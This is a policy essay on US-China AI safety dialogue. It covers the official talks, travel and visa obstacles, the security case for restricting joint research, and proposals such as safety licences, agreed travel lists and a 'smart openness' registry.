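In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI risks and an emergency hotline, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November he was still describing a Shenzhen dialogue at which the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other.

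Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Ng's account of the day mentions no separate session on AI. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). From this we know that the leaders discussed the subject, but not whether their officials held the promised round.

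A photograph caption in Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin five days after the summit, describes the next dialogue as set for November, so the round seemed not to have taken place yet. The caption may, however, repeat the September announcement. Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session since then, or named anyone who attended one.

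The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round, officials may have met without publicity, or the round may have been delayed. An unpublicised meeting looks the least likely, because China's commerce ministry had been willing to publicise such meetings. It announced the New York conversation in September, and on 19 November it announced that a new trade board had met by video six days earlier. It had less reason to keep quiet about an AI meeting that both presidents had already promised. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives their officials another chance to meet.

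### Invitations that Chinese companies turned down

In a few reported cases, Chinese developers have avoided contact with foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to that February's AI summit in Paris. It also reported that the founder of another leading Chinese start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024, following guidance from Beijing. Both accounts came from unnamed sources.

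The cancelled trip is stronger evidence than Liang's absence from the Paris summit, because the report gives official guidance as the reason for the cancellation. Liang seldom appears in public even in China, and he was busy running a company that its R1 model had just made famous, so he might have declined the invitation under any travel rules. His absence was still a loss for anyone hoping to build a network, since the summit brought together ministers and the heads of frontier developers from many countries, and attending did not require a US visa.

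In July 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first such visit in seven years. The delegates met officials, diplomats, think-tank experts and business representatives, but some of the leading Chinese technology companies would not meet them. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said of the missed meetings "that is itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

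Travel rules cannot explain this refusal, because nobody at the companies would have had to leave the country. Beijing may have discouraged the meetings, and analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected an increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies also had their own reasons to refuse. The commission reports to Congress on threats from China, and its delegates arrived while the US government was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company lawyer would have advised against the meeting even if Beijing had not objected. Engineers from the same companies might be more willing to talk to an American safety researcher who had no power to recommend sanctions.

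Holding a meeting in China removes the need for exit approval and an American visa, but the company can still refuse to let its employees attend.

### Meetings that went ahead

Other groups had little trouble meeting in the second half of 2026. Beijing hosted the third round of a general Track 1.5 dialogue on 25 August, according to *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (廖, 2026). On 12 November it hosted a political dialogue with Americans from political parties, business and foreign policy. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists Chinese participants from government departments, think tanks, universities and civil society groups. Neither meeting was about AI. They show that Americans with political or business connections can still travel to Beijing and find people to talk to, but they don't show that these visitors can meet engineers.

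Experts in Washington also kept discussing the official talks. Brookings held a panel on them in October, which China Daily covered in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), and scheduled an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for 23 November. Online events require no visas and let strangers hear each other's views, but they are poorly suited to the private conversations in which people decide whom to trust.

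The best evidence against a general closure of contacts is a visit to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 by a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. The delegation briefed technical staff and other employees (Maxwell 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Its members were evidently able to leave China and enter the United States in the same autumn that Beijing reportedly extended its travel restrictions to the families of some AI executives. The visit also gave them direct contact with engineers at a frontier developer, which the digital economy dialogue had not offered its delegates.

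Concordia's staff do not build frontier models, so Beijing has less reason to fear what they might give away. This may be why staff at such organisations can travel when engineers cannot. Yuyuan Tantian's post mentions many third-party organisations that shuttle between the two countries. In a crisis, a go-between could find the right person at OpenAI and probably knows people at Chinese developers too. But technical questions take longer to answer through a go-between, and details get lost.

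The post also describes conversations with a former OpenAI engineer, participants in the Track 2 talks and California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could build trust with China first while Washington moved more slowly. People like these can speak more freely than a developer's current staff, but a former engineer's knowledge goes out of date within months, and a state senator cannot authorise anyone to share controlled information.

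### An invented example of a shrinking pool

Several modest obstacles can add up to a large one, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 200 people in China know enough about AI safety to help in a crisis, and that 40% of them know an American counterpart personally. An organiser invites those 80 people to a workshop in San Francisco. Half get exit approval, and 70% of those also get an American visa, which leaves 28 people who can attend.

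In a separate example of 50 employees of China's frontier developers, the same share know an American counterpart and the same share of approved travellers get a visa, but the authorities approve only 10% of their trips.

| Who is left | 200 experts | 50 frontier developers' staff |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 50 |
| Know an American counterpart | 80 | 20 |
| Also get exit approval | 40 | 2 |
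| Also get an American visa | 28 | 1.4 |

Twenty-eight of the 200 experts and one or two of the 50 employees reach San Francisco. Moving the workshop to a third country that admits them all would raise attendance to 40 experts but only two employees, because 18 of the 20 employees who know an American fail to get exit approval. If the Americans travelled to Shanghai instead, as many as 80 experts and 20 employees could attend, provided their employers let them.

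In both groups, most of the losses come before anyone applies to travel, because 120 of the 200 experts and 30 of the 50 employees know no American. Easier conference visas would do little to help them in an emergency next month. They would need earlier opportunities to study, work or publish with Americans.

The example depends heavily on the 10% approval rate, which no published figure supports. If the authorities approved half of the employees' trips, seven of the 50 would reach San Francisco, enough for one side of a small workshop.

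The calculation also assumes that people who know Americans get approval and visas at the same rate as everyone else. They might get visas more often, because consular officers can see that they went home after earlier visits. But Chinese officials might consider them a greater risk and refuse approval more often. The calculation leaves out the American side, where a university or funding agency can also discourage someone from attending. It also treats all 28 travellers as equally useful, though one engineer who can phone both a company's chief executive and an old friend at OpenAI may be more useful than the other 27 combined.

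To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would need to know how many Chinese AI safety experts have a personal contact in the United States, and how often their employers or the authorities refuse to let them travel. They would also need US visa data that separates out AI researchers, and the same figures for an earlier year, such as 2017, to tell whether the pool has shrunk or was always small.

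Organisers of unofficial talks could supply some of the data on who can still take part. They know whom they invited, who declined, and who dropped out when a permit or visa did not arrive. Most keep their lists private so that participants can speak frankly, but they could publish totals without naming anyone.

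## The security case for restrictions and proposals for exceptions

Judging whether the restrictions are justified requires weighing any security benefits against the contacts lost. American advocates of tighter rules have evidence that joint research has helped China's armed forces.

### Evidence of theft and military use

UMC's guilty plea and Linwei Ding's conviction leave no serious doubt that some thefts occurred. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing in June 2026 that China also acquires technology through academic collaboration and commercial investment (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Because joint research is usually legal, prosecutors can't stop it, so advocates of restriction want to control it through funding rules.

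The House Select Committee on China, chaired by Representative John Moolenaar, has made the most detailed security case for restrictions. Its report *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) counts Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese partners and presents case studies. One concerns American participation in hypersonics research with a university that supports the Chinese army's hypersonic weapons programme. In another, joint work on nitrogen with a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences allegedly led to more powerful explosives and helped China develop nuclear weapons.

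The committee's best evidence is a document it attributes to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a government body. The document describes a 12-year partnership between a Chinese institution and an American professor who had worked on Pentagon-funded research for more than a decade. It credits the partnership with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. The document may exaggerate the partnership's success, but a Chinese statement that the work had military value is much stronger evidence than a co-author's affiliation.

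Most of the committee's evidence is joint papers, which show that two groups worked together but not what the Chinese army gained. The two countries produced about 45,000 joint papers in 2022, according to the Quincy Institute. At that rate, the 700 defence-linked papers the committee found over two years would be less than 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher because the committee counted only research with Pentagon support.

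Other studies identify more specific defence ties, which addresses the complaint that "defence-linked" is too vague. The research security group CRSI (2026) examined US collaborations with laboratories that the Chinese government itself designates as defence laboratories. *Containment Breach*, by the House Select Committee on China, describes US government scientists at national laboratories who co-wrote papers with Chinese defence organisations on topics including electronic warfare and deceiving radar.

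Universities reply that most of this work is fundamental research, which anyone can read once it is published. The House Select Committee on China's *From Ph.D. to PLA* counters that this label makes research "more easily exploitable". If China can read the published paper anyway, the extra danger of collaboration comes from what the paper leaves out, such as which approaches failed and how to make a difficult experiment work. This unpublished knowledge can help a weapons programme, but it also helps scientists judge whom to believe in an emergency, so no rule can stop all of the harm while keeping all of the benefit.

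The committee also found that Pentagon offices did not share their risk assessments, even when reviewing the same person, and that some could not see their own organisation's grant records. It found that nobody checked grants after awarding them. These administrative failures are good reasons to improve screening, but they do not show that careful screening would fail and only a ban would work.

Moolenaar now wants a government-wide ban on researchers using federal money to collaborate with organisations on restricted lists. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) announced his bill in May. According to the law firm Choate (2026), the bill counts co-authorship, data sharing, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students as collaboration. It would therefore cover most of the ways scientists come to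 know each other well, if a federal grant pays for them.

### Four risks in working together on AI safety

AI safety research raises a further problem because some of its techniques also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, made models better behaved and much more useful as products. An American who helped a Chinese company improve such a technique might strengthen a competitor.

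Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in such cooperation. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help a rival more than it helps one's own side. It could also expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weaknesses of a power grid, which researchers would need to know to estimate whether a model could shut it down. Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table summarises how Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four kinds of work.

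| Risk | Verifying claims about AI | Shared protocols | Shared computers and software | Testing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI everywhere | Unlikely if the check only confirms a known fact | Unlikely, because protocols record existing practice | Possible, because general tools speed up other research | Mostly indirect, when developers aim for a high score |
| Helps the rival more | Low if both sides already know the facts | Minimal | Less likely, because both sides can see and use the resource | Higher for methods that bring out a model's full ability |
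| Exposes other secrets | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | Avoidable by choosing other topics | Possible if it builds on national systems | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias |
| Allows deliberate harm | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance | Little direct risk, though states may bend standards in their favour | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors | Low for shared question sets, higher for joint testing |

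Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation. Verification checks a claim somebody has already made. If both countries agreed to declare how much computing power they used to train a model, a device on the chips could confirm the amount without revealing how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty similarly allowed observation flights over other countries only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against sabotage, the partners could publish the verification software and pay outsiders to find flaws in it.

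Protocols are among the safest subjects for joint work because they are written procedures that mostly record what both sides already know. One example would be a shared definition of an AI incident, with rules on who must report what to whom. This work is also among the most urgent, because the two governments have not published such rules for their incident channel.

Model testing is harder because good testers try to get the best performance out of a system. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A Chinese tester who learned a new technique like this from an American could also build it into products.

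These assessments are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Two of them work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in showing that some cooperation is safe. Still, the group's method of sorting projects by subject exposes a weakness in American policy, because the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation mainly restrict partners by institution. For example, an American professor needs a waiver to use a Pentagon grant for work with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, even if they are only writing a shared definition of an AI incident.

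Advocates of restriction reasonably answer that names are easy to check, while officials and scientists could argue for months about whether a project is really about safety. A partner could also label a project as safety research to get it approved.

The US and China recognise many of the same dangers, at least in writing. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump cancelled the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. The overlap helps organisers choose topics for dialogue, but it does not show that either government would share sensitive information about them.

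### The costs of restriction

Civil rights advocate John Yang told the June hearing that the United States should use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" against theft. At another hearing in July, Democrats on Moolenaar's committee raised a different threat to American science. They blamed the Trump administration's budget cuts, and policies that frighten away talented researchers, for weakening national security (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Transcript of Ranking Member Khanna’s Opening Statement*, 2026).

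In a Quincy Institute paper, Denis Simon and Caroline Wagner argue that restrictions harm the United States more than China. Joint papers fell by nearly 20% between 2017 and 2022, while Chinese science kept growing in volume and influence. Over about a decade, joint work on advanced applications of neural networks fell by 54%. Simon and Wagner conclude that China no longer depends on American partners, and that Americans know less than they did about what Chinese laboratories can do.

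This argument is convincing for science in general, where China now produces almost twice as many papers as the United States. It does not rebut the hypersonics case, because one collaboration could help develop a particular weapon even if Chinese science as a whole would manage without Americans. The Quincy Institute also favours a less confrontational foreign policy, and its paper covers the benefits of joint work in more detail than known military misuse.

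Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes a similar argument about government talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports her view that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. Without it, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

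Chu's reasoning may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it could also persuade Beijing to keep its engineers at home. If Americans say they attend meetings to find weaknesses they can exploit, Chinese security officials can quote them to justify tighter exit approval. Chinese participants also learn about American systems, so dialogue benefits American security only if the United States learns more than it reveals, or if both sides benefit from avoiding an accident.

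Cai Cuihong of China's Fudan University has warned against using AI security to justify limits on scientific exchange. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* lists the three principles she proposes instead: exchange should be reciprocal, and China should not have to fit into rules that Washington has written alone; cooperation should focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control; and other countries should have a say in global AI governance.

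Her warning applies equally to Beijing's reported travel limits on AI engineers. Under her first principle, the two sides would exchange methods for testing models, but Bucknall and colleagues rate this as one of the riskier areas. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also suggests technical exchanges on testing. American security officials may therefore be least willing to allow exchanges on the subjects Chinese experts most want to discuss.

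### Whether an official channel is enough

The governments' new incident channel could reduce the need for private contacts. Such contacts can also do damage in a crisis, because an engineer who reassures a friend in Beijing may be wrong or may contradict what the White House is telling the Chinese government.

An official channel needs people who understand the problem, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments keep their experts too far from their decision-makers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models of any organization outside the AI companies, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because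 he had worked at Anthropic. China has no government body with clear authority to judge the risks of its most advanced models.

Some of the officials who know most about AI risks may be the least free to discuss them. Since April 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. The staff who do this work would know what a dangerous answer looks like, but they could tell a Chinese counterpart very little about it.

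The 2024 Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran them, rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority. Members of the unofficial groups that kept meeting could help new officials understand what their predecessors had agreed.

An official channel would therefore probably reduce the number of private contacts needed in a crisis, but would not replace them. Governments could use it to send warnings and make commitments. Scientists who had met before could help each government interpret the technical details and judge whether the other side's explanation was plausible.

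### What each exception would change

Most proposals for protecting AI safety contacts remove one or two obstacles and leave the rest.

Holding meetings in third countries spares Chinese participants the American visa but not the need for approval to leave China. It therefore mainly helps professors and policy specialists, not engineers whom Beijing will not allow to travel. American export law also applies abroad, so an engineer who needs a licence to explain something to someone in California would generally need one to explain it to the same person in Singapore.

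**Online work** removes the need for either side to travel and can go beyond video calls. An American developer could let a Chinese team send questions to a model through a controlled connection and record its answers without receiving the model's weights. Chinese data and secrecy laws would still apply, and showing export-controlled source code on a shared screen could still count as an export. The Chinese company could also refuse to let its staff take part.

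**Written legal guidance** would not change what is legal, but it would help where institutions are stricter than the law. The Commerce Department could state, for example, that sharing a model's scores on a safety test normally requires no licence, even if the scores are unpublished. An export office would have less reason to refuse a harmless request, and a conference would be less likely to repeat the NeurIPS mistake.

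**A licence for safety research** could make more exchange legal. It could let an American company warn an organisation on the Entity List about a dangerous fault without first publishing the details. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions that let American companies work with Chinese organisations on technical standards, which is a partial precedent. The Commerce Department would have to limit the licence carefully, because instructions for detecting a software weakness may also help someone exploit it. The licence could cover the information needed to recognise and stop a fault, but still require approval for tools that find new ones.

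A Chinese engineer replying to such a warning might need permission under China's export rules, so the arrangement would work properly only if Beijing adopted a matching exception. An American licence would also not change visas, exit approval or limits on federal grants.

**Agreed travel permission** would address both governments' travel controls at once. Each side could name perhaps 50 scientists and engineers, and both could promise to decide on their visas and exit approvals within two weeks. Neither government appears to have proposed such a list. It would help engineers at frontier developers most, because the other exceptions do not address their need for exit approval.

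It would also give officials more control over who takes part. They might choose loyal administrators instead of the engineers who understand the systems, and they would probably leave out younger researchers without a reputation. Some experts might refuse to join a list that could attract the attention of foreign intelligence services. Either government could also suspend the arrangement during a dispute.

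### Smart openness

Simon and Wagner propose a broader system they call "smart openness". Each agency would sort subjects into green, amber and red lists. Researchers could normally work with Chinese partners on green subjects, such as earthquakes and many kinds of medicine. Amber subjects, which include some AI research, would require extra safeguards. Joint work on red subjects, such as hypersonics, would be forbidden.

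A team would enter its members, funding and plans in a registry before starting work, and could not draw grant money without a registration number. Each project would specify the access that each side must provide, such as hours on an instrument or the size of a dataset. If the Chinese partners did not provide it, the project would stop. Officials would review the lists every year and could loosen or tighten them.

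The registry would help university lawyers, who now have to guess whether a project is acceptable. It might also reduce the chilling effect, since a researcher with a registration number could show that officials had known about the project from the start. But scientists who remember the China Initiative might see the registry as a list of suspects. Simon and Wagner respond to the concern about foreign spies by saying that the registry would be "classified by design", yet ordinary scientists and university staff would have to use it.

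The colour lists might also block some useful safety work. Simon and Wagner put advanced cryptography on the red list, but some methods for verifying claims about AI depend on it. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification relatively safe, so a list organised by scientific field could ban one of the better subjects for cooperation.

The review that Simon and Wagner recommend for papers on amber subjects would give reviewers 10 to 14 days to identify sensitive details and suggest cuts. If researchers had to accept those cuts on security grounds, their project could lose the export exemption for fundamental research. They could then need a licence for discussions that don't require one today. The review would have to remain advisory to avoid this.

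Smart openness would also do little to make travel easier. It would record how long visas and permits take, and panels of officials and experts could try to resolve delays, but nobody would have to issue a visa or exit approval. Because the system relies mostly on federal grants, it would have little power over private AI companies.

### The 2024 science agreement as a test case

The United States and China tried a cautious form of openness when they renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024. Earlier versions described cooperation in broad terms and assumed that each side would give the other similar access. According to Simon and Wagner, the new text requires such reciprocity. It also sets rules for sharing and protecting data, requires agencies to review joint projects, and commits the governments to creating a binding way to settle disputes. The colour lists and the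 registry are Simon and Wagner's own proposals and are not part of the agreement.

The renewal also narrowed the agreement's subject matter. The State Department said at the time that the agreement covered only basic research and would not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that Washington says includes AI. The agreement formally governs cooperation between government agencies, so it does not exempt professors from funding rules or permit companies to share models. Simon and Wagner argue that it also influences universities and companies.

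AI safety fits awkwardly within these limits. Research into why neural networks fail could count as basic research, but it might also improve them, so American officials could reject it as help with an emerging technology. A shared definition of an AI incident looks easier to defend because it would not make any system more capable. It may not count as research, though, in which case the governments' new AI dialogue could be a more natural place to negotiate it.

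A safety protocol under the agreement could be modeled on an existing one for earthquake science. In 2009 three American agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a protocol on earthquakes and volcanoes with Chinese counterparts. Joint work in this field has continued while AI collaboration has shrunk. NIST now also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it has experience in both fields. It could propose a similar protocol for AI that lists the facts each side should record after an accident and the office that should receive them.

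Earthquakes are an easier subject for information sharing than AI accidents, because AI systems are built by companies that compete with one another. A report on an AI accident could expose a company to lawsuits and show rivals what its newest model can do. Companies would hold most of the evidence, and an agreement between government agencies could not by itself make them hand it over.
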